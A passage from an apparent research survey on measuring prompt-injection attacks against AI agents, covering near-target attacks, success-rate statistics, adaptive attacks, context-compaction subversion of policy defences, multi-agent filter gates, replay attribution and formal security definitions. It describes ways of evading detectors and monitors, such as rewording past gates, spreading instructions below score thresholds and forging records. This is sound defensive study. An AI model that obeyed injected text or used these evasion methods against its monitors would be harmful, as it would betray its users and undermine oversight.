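In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study "near-target" injections, whose intended result resembles the legitimate one but contains an incorrect or harmful change. In one task from their benchmark, NTBench, a user wants to schedule a recurring Spotify payment of the usual amount, 50.0. A conventional attack is meant to make the agent change the user's password, while the near-target attacks are meant to make it schedule 51.0 instead or start the payment a day late. The change to 51.0 is nearly the same as the false 2 per cent handling charge, so NTBench comes close to measuring partial injection directly.

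For each task, NTBench has three attacks that aim at an incorrect result, three that aim at a harmful one, and three conventional attacks with goals taken from existing benchmarks. The language tasks include answering questions, summarising and completing code. Gong and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and gave every model the same ones. The table shows, for five of the seven models, the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attacks of a given kind worked.

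| Model | Language, conventional | Language, incorrect | Language, harmful | AgentDojo, conventional | AgentDojo, incorrect | AgentDojo, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
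| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |

On language tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked safer than Claude Opus 5 under conventional attacks, but it was considerably more likely than Claude Opus 5 to give the incorrect answers that attackers asked for. On code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate went from 0 to 56.6 per cent. Meta-SecAlign-70B did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol against all three types of attack on language tasks, even though its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

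Because models make mistakes without any attacker, Gong and colleagues do not count a deviation as a successful attack if it also appears in a run without the injection. This is cruder than subtracting a baseline. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 10 per cent of runs with or without the attack. The attack has no effect, but the mistake will appear only in the attacked run in 9 per cent of attempts (0.1 × 0.9), and these count as successes. The error is probably small here, because each attack is meant to cause one specific mistake and most of the models ran with random sampling turned off.

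The gap on the agent tasks may partly reflect different criteria for success. A near-target attack succeeds if the agent makes one matching tool call, whereas AgentDojo's own goals require a change in the simulated environment and can take many steps. The language tasks don't have this problem, because a language model judged every type of attack. It agreed with human experts in 91 to 93 per cent of audited cases. The experts also confirmed that 91 per cent of the "incorrect" targets for language tasks were wrong and 87 per cent of the "harmful" ones were harmful.

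*On Task, Off Track* therefore provides good evidence that a low ASR on conventional goals is a poor guide to how often attacks cause small deviations. It doesn't show that small deviations do as much damage as conventional attacks, because it counts a payment that starts a day late the same as one that goes to a thief.

A smaller experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* suggests the same conclusion. The paper classifies an attack as on-topic if its goal is an unauthorised change to the information or actions in the user's task, such as reporting a $500 invoice total as $50. The experiment began with 40 AgentDojo workspace cases in which no attack succeeded. A language model then rewrote each attack to be on-topic, to change only the content of the agent's actions or replies, and to take effect only under a stated condition.

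With GPT-5.6 Luna and no added defence, seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Eight succeeded with MELON, three with PromptArmor, three with a small text classifier and one with CaMeL. The rate could only rise because the original cases had no successes, but seven out of 40 is more than chance would easily explain. The rewriting changed three properties at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from staying on topic.

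### What utility under attack adds

Utility under attack captures some of the damage that ASR misses, much as suppression captures lost information that contamination misses. If the user's task requires a payment of exactly $100, sending $102 fails the task, but ASR doesn't count the error if the attacker wanted something else. In the original AgentDojo tests, most models' task completion rates were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack than without one.

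Defences with the same attack success rate can differ in how many of the users' tasks the agent completes. PromptArmor and the text classifier each let three of the rewritten attacks through, but the agent completed 90 per cent of the tasks with PromptArmor and 40 per cent with the classifier. With CaMeL, which let only one through, it completed 27.5 per cent.

However, utility under attack doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have given a false answer or become distracted, or a defence may have stopped its run. The measure also depends on how thoroughly a program checks the result. A hotel summary might contain every fact the program checks for and still steer the reader towards the attacker's hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an injection in a hotel's listing makes the agent always recommend that hotel but doesn't otherwise hijack the agent.

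### How much depends on the attacks tried

Even for a single event, the relevant quantity is the best possible attack's probability of success. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines the attacker's aim as maximizing this probability over all texts of a given length. A test can try only a tiny fraction of these texts, so here too the measured ASR is a lower bound.

An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over many attempts can be far below that of the best attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their goal, but a real attacker needs only one that works. In AgentDojo, GPT-4o's ASR ranged from 23 to 48 per cent with small changes to the attack's wording. Choosing the best of four texts for each case gave an ASR about 10 percentage points higher than using the best single text for every case.

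The effect is much larger when testers adapt their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The defences were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the rate exceeded 90 per cent for most of the defences under adaptive testing. For Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent on AgentDojo.

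Automated attacks did not reach the maximum either. An automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected subset of scenarios, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can only fail to break a defence, not prove it robust. They also warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, because the tests used different set-ups.

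Newer models seem harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still succeed where fixed ones fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed attacks against DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded in under 10 per cent of cases with no defence, and in none when the detector PIGuard was active. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2 per cent of cases despite PIGuard, which also reduced benign utility from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent.

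*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent. In the banking setting, with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, its attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases where the user left the choice of action open and 13.9 per cent of cases where the request specified everything. Changing a benchmark's mix of tasks can therefore raise or lower its overall ASR.

### What zero successes can show

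Chance limits what a test can show even if the attacks are representative. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack's true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For n = 100, this equals 0.05 when p is 0.0295, so zero successes in 100 trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a success. AgentDojo's 629 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals provide less evidence than 629 independent trials would, because many pairs share a task or a goal.

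A low rate per attempt can also become a high one when the attacker tries again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance. If the attack instead always works on one target in 100 and never on the rest, its average success rate is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target are no more likely to succeed than one.

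Published results fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety-test report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the second figure would be almost 100 per cent, so some targets must have been much more resistant than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

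If attackers only repeat the same attack, the formula gives the highest possible success rate over several attempts for a given average rate per attempt, because differences between targets can only lower it. Attackers who learn from their failures can do better. A rate per attempt is therefore hard to interpret without results for larger numbers of attempts.

### What the laboratories report

The Opus 4.6 card gives separate results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, which is useful because success rates varied greatly between settings. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

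Anthropic's later model, Claude Opus 5, did better in other settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model's system card gives an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but the article's title goes further than the evidence. If each browser scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

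In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported how often prompt injections succeeded against its models. Indirect injections succeeded at average rates of 3.77 per cent against the Sol model, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

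Sol's 3.77 per cent should not be compared with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent, because the first is a rate per attempt and the second is a rate after 15 attempts. Sol's rate after 15 attempts would be about 44 per cent if each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, but it would stay at 3.77 per cent if a few targets failed every time and the rest never did. Converting both figures to the same number of attempts would not make them comparable, because the attacks and test environments also differ.

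Both companies have since released newer models. In a September 2026 note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to an attack success rate of zero in an injection test.

Testing models with the same set of attacks allows a fairer comparison between companies. On NTBench's language tasks, attacks meant to cause incorrect answers succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, 19.2 per cent against Claude Opus 5 and 33.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for Sol and set it to low for the other two, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

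## How does influence build up over many steps?

An agent may read untrusted text dozens of times in one task, so a limit on each step protects the user only if the total stays small too. If a program reveals the last bit of a fixed untrusted value in one run and its last two bits in the next, adding the runs gives 3 bits, although the total is 2. Clarkson and Schneider avoid this by updating the probabilities of the untrusted value after each run, so the second run adds only the one new bit.

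### When per-step figures add up

The chain rule for mutual information does the same for any sequence of outputs. If Yᵢ is the output of step i, then

I(U; Y₁, …, Yₙ | T) = Σ I(U; Yᵢ | T, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term counts only what a step reveals beyond the earlier steps. These terms always add up to the exact total, but the figures I(U; Yᵢ | T), which ignore earlier steps, may not. Their sum is too high when outputs repeat each other, as in the program above, and too low when outputs reveal something only in combination. Suppose an agent writes down a random bit, then writes whether it matches a bit in a document. Each output alone shares 0 bits of information with the document, but the two together reveal the document's bit.

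Limits on capacity are safer to add. If step i has at most Nᵢ possible outcomes whatever happened before it, no term can exceed log₂ Nᵢ, so the sum of these limits is never too low. The sum is exact when the attacker can choose every outcome freely, but too high when one outcome restricts the next. It can be too low if Nᵢ is estimated from runs without an attacker. For example, suppose an agent checks whether an email requests a payment and, if it does, picks one of 1,000 payees. Logs of email that never requests payment would include only the check, giving a limit of 1 bit, but an attacker can choose among 1,001 outcomes, or about 10 bits.

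An attacker who supplies new text at each step can avoid the overlap in Clarkson and Schneider's program. If the second run used a new random value, the two runs would reveal 1 bit of one value and 2 bits of another, so adding them to get 3 bits would be correct.

If the attacker can also see the agent's earlier outputs, mutual information may count influence that runs the wrong way. Suppose an agent posts a coin flip at every step and ignores everything it reads, while an attacker copies each result into the next page. After 20 steps, the pages and the posts share 19 bits, although the attacker has influenced nothing. Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, in *Information Flow in Interactive Systems*, deal with such feedback by using directed information. With the request held fixed, it is

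Σ I(U₁, …, Uᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁),

which counts only what the text so far reveals about the next output. In the coin-flip example it is 0. The limits log₂ Nᵢ apply to this sum as well.

### Twenty yes-or-no answers

Suppose a planner learns about untrusted text only through a type-restricted interface, which returns one yes-or-no answer at each of 20 steps. The attacker can then select among up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) paths. The attacker has the full 20 bits of influence only if they can set every answer independently and every sequence of answers makes the agent behave differently. If the planner asks the same question about the same document at every step, there may be only two paths. Thirty-four independently set answers would be enough to specify any ten-digit account number, although the agent would still need some way to turn the answers into digits.

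Mestel (2019) proves in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that counting paths remains correct for deterministic systems when the two sides react to each other. Mestel also shows that if such a system has finitely many internal states, the flow grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm. Yes-or-no answers at every step produce proportional growth, so 40 steps give 40 bits. If untrusted text can only stop a fixed sequence of calls, the growth is logarithmic, with 21 possible outcomes (4.4 bits) for 20 steps and 41 (5.4 bits) for 40 steps.

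Mestel interprets logarithmic flow as safe and proportional flow as dangerous. That makes sense for a secret that leaks gradually, but an attacker sometimes needs only one well-chosen outcome, such as stopping a sequence just before the agent revokes a stolen password.

### What a summary can pass on

Agents often read a document once and then work from a summary. Let S be the summary and Y everything the agent does afterwards. If the document can affect Y only through S, the data-processing inequality holds:

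I(U; Y | T) ≤ I(U; S | T).

The proof applies the chain rule to I(U; S, Y | T) in both orders:

I(U; S | T) + I(U; Y | S, T) = I(U; Y | T) + I(U; S | Y, T).

The second term on the left is zero, because Y contains no more information about U once S is known. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

Repeated use of a summary doesn't add influence. If 20 later steps all depend on the same one-bit summary, the attacker still has at most 1 bit of influence in total, instead of the 20 bits that separate one-bit answers would allow. But this limit doesn't hold if the agent can reopen the original document, and it is of little use when the summary is free text. By the earlier count of 1,661 bits per 100 tokens, a 500-token summary can carry more than 8,000 bits.

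A low limit in bits doesn't prevent the harm from growing. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for a shop. In the unattacked run, the agent issues two approved refunds and notes that a third order has already been refunded. In the attacked run, a tool result contains a false claim that this earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then refunds the order again, for $3,612.59. Because the genuine records supplied those details, the false claim only had to determine whether the agent paid, a choice of at most 1 bit. If the claim had led the agent to change a recurring payment instead, the same bit could have caused a loss every month.

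### Memory

Text that an agent saves to memory can influence it long after the original is gone. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines this kind of attack without requiring an exact copy to survive, since the agent may summarise, transform or index the text before storing it. The attack succeeds if influence derived from that text reaches a later session and moves the agent towards the attacker's goal. The attacker does not need to know what the user will ask in that session.

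Memory also gives attackers more chances. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) considers the probability that one interaction leaves untrusted content in memory the agent can later retrieve. If that probability were 0.1 per cent and interactions were independent, the chance of at least one such entry after 1,000 interactions would be 63 per cent. The paper also cites MINJA, an attack with a 98.2 per cent success rate at planting instructions that persisted across sessions.

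### Summaries that replace the user's words

When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the program running it asks a model to summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In every case the program inserted the summary as a user message.

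Compaction can undermine defences such as Progent, which reads the latest user message and derives a policy listing the tools and arguments the agent may use. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a bank transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't require it. After compaction, the summary becomes the latest user message and lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, so the new policy permits that payment.

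Fei and colleagues tested the effect of position by putting each summary either in the user's place or in a tool result. Progent named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 policies when the summary was in the user's place. It named the account in none of 28 when the same text was in a tool result, because the step that writes the policy doesn't read tool results.

The data-processing inequality suggests that a policy can't name an account that the summary leaves out, except by guessing. Fei and colleagues prove a bound on such guesses. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, so if the identifier has h bits of unpredictability (min-entropy), the chance that the policy contains it is at most

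ℓ² · 2⁻ʰ.

For a random ten-digit account and a policy of 1,000 characters, this is 0.01 per cent. In the experiments, 918 of 1,472 summaries omitted the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies included it.

However, a policy can permit a payment to the attacker without naming the account. Among 410 banking policies based on summaries that had omitted the account, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, typically because they did not restrict the recipient. Fei and colleagues ran the agent under such stored policies, and it completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 runs. Each time, it found the account by rereading the poisoned item, so the summary was not the only way the attacker's text could influence the agent.

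In the most worrying test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asks to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 per cent), and those that GPT-5.5 wrote allowed it in 59 per cent. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed that payment.

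Better summarising does not solve this. When summaries retained the attacker's identifier from an injected instruction, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged it in 219 of 220 cases, but they rarely flagged an account that the attacker had written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that if a system sees only text, and not who wrote it, its acceptance rate for legitimate records can exceed its rate for forged ones by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of legitimate and forged records. That distance is zero if the forgery is perfect.

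Their defence therefore gives the agent and the policy generator different inputs. It attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and copies those messages unchanged through compaction. Before deriving a policy, it checks that the messages are all present and in order. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. The agent can still read the summary. The table shows 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

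| Policy based on | Agent reads | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| summary | summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| latest user message only | summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| all tagged user messages | summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| all tagged user messages | summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| all tagged user messages | user messages only | 1 | 26 |
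| original request, no compaction | full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Moving the summary from the user turn to a tool result accounts for most of the improvement in this test, since that change did almost as well without the tags. The tags matter when the latest message depends on an earlier one. In the rent example, "pay this month's rent" doesn't name the landlord's account, so a policy based on that message alone never restricted the recipient. With zero attacks in 40 runs, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent.

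The failure also depends on deriving a new policy for each request. Progent's own integrations derive one policy per session, and no later summary can change it. But with that fixed policy, the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 when it got a new policy.

### Messages between agents

In a system with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, often without any mark of where the content came from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Attacks that spread by manipulating the coordinating agent succeeded 28 per cent of the time and did the most damage when they worked, because a single compromised agent could affect the whole system.

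*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu et al., 2026) places six checks, or gates, on text going from the user to the planner, from the planner to the workers, from tools and memory to the workers, and from the workers towards the final answer. Each gate converts every sentence into an embedding and measures its similarity to 20 known attack phrases. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences. Below 0.42, it passes the full text.

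A gate can make three decisions, so its decision carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about the text. If the next agent received only the decision, six gates would pass at most 9.5 bits. But the next agent also receives any text that the gate allows through, which can carry far more, so the 1.58 bits do not limit the attacker's influence. Hossain and colleagues note this for shortened text, and it applies even more strongly to text that passes unchanged.

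The table shows attack success rates with and without the gates, from 30 runs in each case. In the last row, an added instruction pushes all the workers towards the same answer.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, no gates | Qwen3-4B, gates | Llama 3.1 8B, no gates | Llama 3.1 8B, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction in the user's prompt | 80.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| same aim, reworded | 63.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
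| instruction in a tool result | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| instruction to all workers | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The gates stop familiar wording in the user's prompt, but rewording defeats them almost completely. They blocked all 30 tool-result attacks on each of five models. Without the gates, three of those models still resisted all 30 attacks. On a fourth, GPT-5, the cloud provider's filter stopped 24 and the model resisted the other six. An attack counted as successful if a fixed marker appeared in the final answer, and three of the 20 attack phrases contain that marker. This made the gates' task easier in principle, but when Hossain and colleagues replaced the marker with a random string, the gates still blocked 178 of 180 tool and memory attacks on the two open models.

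### Mapping the routes and replaying the run

A provenance graph records how the parts of a trajectory depend on each other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version whose nodes include documents, tool results, memory entries, messages and reasoning steps. Its links have types that distinguish influence from support. For example, a false memory entry may cause an action without being good evidence for it. None of the benchmarks in the paper's catalogue tests the complete chain from sources to outcome.

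Such a graph shows where influence could have travelled but not how much did. If every link had a known limit in bits, the maximum-flow method that McCamant and Ernst use for ordinary programs would bound the total influence. A missing link, such as a memory file nobody logged, would invalidate the bound.

Replay estimates the effect directly. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents by deleting one retrieved document at one step, keeping everything before that step unchanged, and letting the agent continue from there. The document's effect then includes any later change, such as a different search or memory entry. Tests that hold the agent's own earlier text fixed miss changes to that text, but replay includes them if it starts before the document first had an influence.

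*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure. The tool redraws the agent's action at one step, runs the agent forward many times, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. Redrawing an early action also redraws every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's rule therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount. If an injected message makes a support agent decide on a refund, issue it and write a confirmation, the rule should select the decision rather than the call that issued the refund.

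When two steps cause a failure only together, the tool uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them. In an artificial example, it gave the two steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step a score of about zero. The total of 0.909 almost matched the true value of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples like this one.

Redrawing an action fails to detect the influence of an injection that works every time. If the agent always chooses the refund after reading the message, every redraw produces the same refund, and the measured effect is zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that this zero is a missing measurement rather than evidence of no influence. Replacing the message itself, which Shah's tool also allows, would reveal the effect.

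Mahale shows that holding the later random choices fixed doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a constructed example, one step retrieves a bit, a later step copies it but flips it one time in ten, and the outcome is the average of the two bits. When the later step flips the bit, changing the retrieved bit changes the later one in the opposite direction, so their average stays the same. The total effect is then zero, even though the retrieved bit affects the outcome both directly and through the later step.

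Replays also need to be repeated, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) restarted AgentDojo runs four or eight times each from the point where the agent first read an injection, and measured how much of the variation in outcomes lay between starting points. This share would be 1 if an attack always worked from some starting points and never from others, and 0 if it worked half the time from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B the share was 0.91 without a reasoning phase and 0.62 with one, so the agent's reasoning after it read the injection partly determined whether the attack worked. Among the reasoning agents tested, two runs of the same case had different outcomes up to 35 per cent of the time.

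### Recovery can hide a hijacked decision

Suppose an injection makes an agent schedule a transfer to the attacker at step 5, and the agent notices and cancels it at step 9. The final bank balance would be correct, but the money would have been lost if the agent had run out of time at step 8. By the chain rule, the influence on the whole trajectory is at least as large as the influence on any one step. The final balance is only one result of that trajectory, so it may not show any effect of the attack.

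This pattern occurred in 12 runs of the live study of AttriGuard, where the agent did what the user had authorised after the defence had blocked an unauthorised proposal. Scoring only the outcome would hide those proposals. *AgentDrift* (2026) avoids this by defining the attacker's goal as getting the agent to take at least one action that serves the attacker. In *INFUSE* (2026), a judge model reads all of the agent's reasoning and actions, and can mark a run as compromised if the reasoning adopts the attacker's goal.

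Final checks also miss attacks that get only partway. In Jia and colleagues' banking runs without reasoning, AgentDojo's official check counted 34 per cent of attacks as successful. Counting any harmful call that contained the attacker's account or another identifier raised the figure to 48 per cent.

The refund agent also completed its main task and produced the expected report, which listed the extra refund among the others. Liu and colleagues therefore judge each consequential action just before it happens. Their test set has 3,112 such actions from 479 pairs of attacked and unattacked runs. The attacks had all worked on Claude Code or Codex. Their auditor traces where each part of an action came from and what led the agent to choose that action. Using Claude Sonnet 5, it blocked 86 per cent of the actions that advanced an attack and 6 to 8 per cent of the others. ARGUS blocked 44 to 47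 per cent of the actions that advanced an attack and 16 to 33 per cent of the others. Both auditors worked from recorded runs, and no attacker tried to mislead them.

### Many low scores

A threshold on each step can miss an attack spread over several steps. With a limit of 1 bit per step, 20 yes-or-no answers would all pass, although together they carry 20 bits. A limit on the running total would catch this, but most detectors score how suspicious a text looks, and those scores can't be summed the way bits can.

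Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tests a way of accumulating them. A detector gives each event a score sᵢ, and a running total counts only the excess over k, the median score of harmless events:

gᵢ = max(0, gᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ − k).

Suppose k is 0.43 and the alarm threshold for a single event is 0.50. Four consecutive events that score 0.48 don't trigger this alarm, but they raise the total to 0.20. Four events that score 0.42 add nothing because they are below k. An attacker can also separate the instructions with harmless text that scores below k, so that the total falls back toward zero.

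Corll inserted four mild instructions into an agent's runs on code repositories; together, the instructions would send the code to an attacker. The increase in the running total of scores separated attacked from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.708, while the increase in the highest single score had an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. These figures come from four attacked runs and six harmless ones. In a wider set of file and shopping tasks, the attacks added nothing to the total and its AUROC fell to 0.167, because the detector scored harmful and harmless actions about the same. Accumulation can therefore strengthen a weak signal, but it can't detect an attack if the detector scores each step as harmless.

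## How have researchers defined a tolerated amount of influence?

A threshold on a suspicion score determines when a monitor raises an alarm, but it doesn't define when an agent is secure. Defining security requires a condition, weaker than noninterference, that an agent either meets or fails. The condition has to specify how the agent should behave, which departures from that behaviour matter, and how large a departure is tolerable.

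### A forbidden event and a tolerance

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, relax noninterference in two ways. They hold fixed the information that the agent may legitimately take from the untrusted input, and they look at one forbidden event instead of the whole output. Let L(u) be the permitted information in u, and let u₀ be a harmless input with the same permitted information, so that L(u₀) = L(u). The agent passes with tolerance ε if

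|P(forbidden event | t, u) − P(forbidden event | t, u₀)| ≤ ε

for every u that an attacker with realistic computing power could write. The probabilities are averages over a chosen distribution of tasks. For one fixed attack, the left-hand side is the baseline-corrected attack success rate, but the definition covers all attacks.

In the payment example, let L(u) be the account number that the bank's record lists for Alice, and let the forbidden event be a payment to Mallory. An injected order that raises the probability of this event from 0.01 to 0.95 breaks the condition for any ε below 0.94. Looking up Alice's number doesn't break the condition, because u and u₀ both contain it. Unfortunately, a forged record doesn't break the condition either. If the attacker lists Mallory's number as Alice's, u₀ must list the same number, so the agent pays Mallory in both cases.

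The choice of forbidden event determines whether the definition detects a partial injection. The table uses the earlier example in which an injection made the agent sometimes send $102, pay Mallory or pay nobody.

| Forbidden event | Probability without injection | Probability with injection | Smallest ε that tolerates the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| a payment to Mallory | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| any wrong payment | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
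| anything but the correct payment | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

An agent that never pays anyone would pass all three tests with ε = 0, because the definition compares the agent only with itself.

### A bound made of averages

Alpay and Alpay also bound the risk for an agent with a filter in front of the model and a validator behind it. The filter tries to remove forbidden material, such as an order that names Mallory's account, and the validator checks each action the model proposes. The bound uses four probabilities:

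- q, that the filter leaves the forbidden material in place;
- p, that the model proposes the forbidden action when it can see that material;
- δ, that the model proposes the action even though the filter has removed the material;
- r, that the validator lets a forbidden proposal through.

The forbidden action then goes ahead with probability at most

r(q·p + (1 − q)δ).

Suppose q = 0.1, p = 0.3, δ = 0.001 and r = 0.05. The model proposes the action in about 3.1 per cent of cases (0.03 + 0.0009). The validator lets 5 per cent of those through, so the bound is about 0.15 per cent. Someone who doesn't trust the estimate of p can set it to 1, which raises the bound to about 0.5 per cent.

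The arithmetic is sound, but each of these numbers is an average over a set of cases, and an attacker chooses the cases. For example, the filter might catch every injection in English but miss every one in Welsh, which makes up a tenth of the test set. An attacker who discovers this will write only in Welsh, and q becomes 1.

| What the attacker has found | q | p | r | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
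| nothing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15% |
| text that the filter always misses | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| also wording that the model always obeys | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| also a payment that the validator never stops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The bound would hold against such an attacker only if it used the worst value of each probability over all possible inputs, which no test set can provide.

### Tests on two small models

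*AgentSecBench* tests three kinds of attack. In the first, a document contains an instruction to print a marker. In the second, the context includes another client's secret and a request to reveal it. In the third, a tool result contains an instruction to choose a forbidden tool. Each kind has eight tasks, each with a harmless twin. Alpay and Alpay ran all of them on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with no defence and with each of five defences, for 576 runs in total. The table shows how many of 16 attacks succeeded, and how often the defence removed the forbidden string before the model could read it.

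| Defence | Prints the marker | Reveals the secret | Picks the forbidden tool | Forbidden string removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0% |
| delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0% |
| removal of other clients' records | 0 | 0 | 16 | 33% |
| removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| filter for suspicious phrases | 0 | 2 | 0 | 54% |
| combined removal and filtering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

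Neither model printed the marker without a defence, so that column can't show that any defence helps. Runs with delimiters, which only label the untrusted text, had more leaks and fewer forbidden tool choices, but 16 runs are too few to say much about either change.

The test's design almost guarantees the zeros for the combined defence. The test counts an attack as successful only if an exact string appears in the output, and a model is very unlikely to produce a string it has never seen. The test would miss a paraphrased secret, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. The models also did poorly on the harmless tasks, scoring 0.34 to 0.36 out of 1 for including the expected terms.

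Establishing a small ε takes far more data. Alpay and Alpay give a cautious formula for the chance that a difference measured on n independent pairs is wrong by at least e:

2 exp(−ne²/2).

With 16 pairs, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 0.68 either way. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 74,000 pairs, and the result would still apply only to the attack method tested.

### Keeping outcomes as they were

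A different comparison rules out the agent that never pays anyone. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, compare the defended agent under attack with the original, undefended agent in the same situation without the attack. Let S record whether the agent completed the user's task, and A whether it met the attacker's goal. The condition is

P_defended(S, A | attacked) = P_original(S, A | clean)

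for all four combinations of S and A. An agent that pays nobody now fails, because the original agent usually completes the payment. An agent that usually sends $102 also fails, provided that the check for S requires exactly $100.

However, the condition treats all failures alike unless they meet the attacker's stated goal. Suppose the original agent pays nobody in 3 per cent of clean runs, and the defended agent sends $102 in 3 per cent of runs under attack. Both pay correctly in all other runs. If the stated goal was to pay Mallory, the distributions of S and A are unchanged, so the defended agent meets the condition despite the attack's effect.

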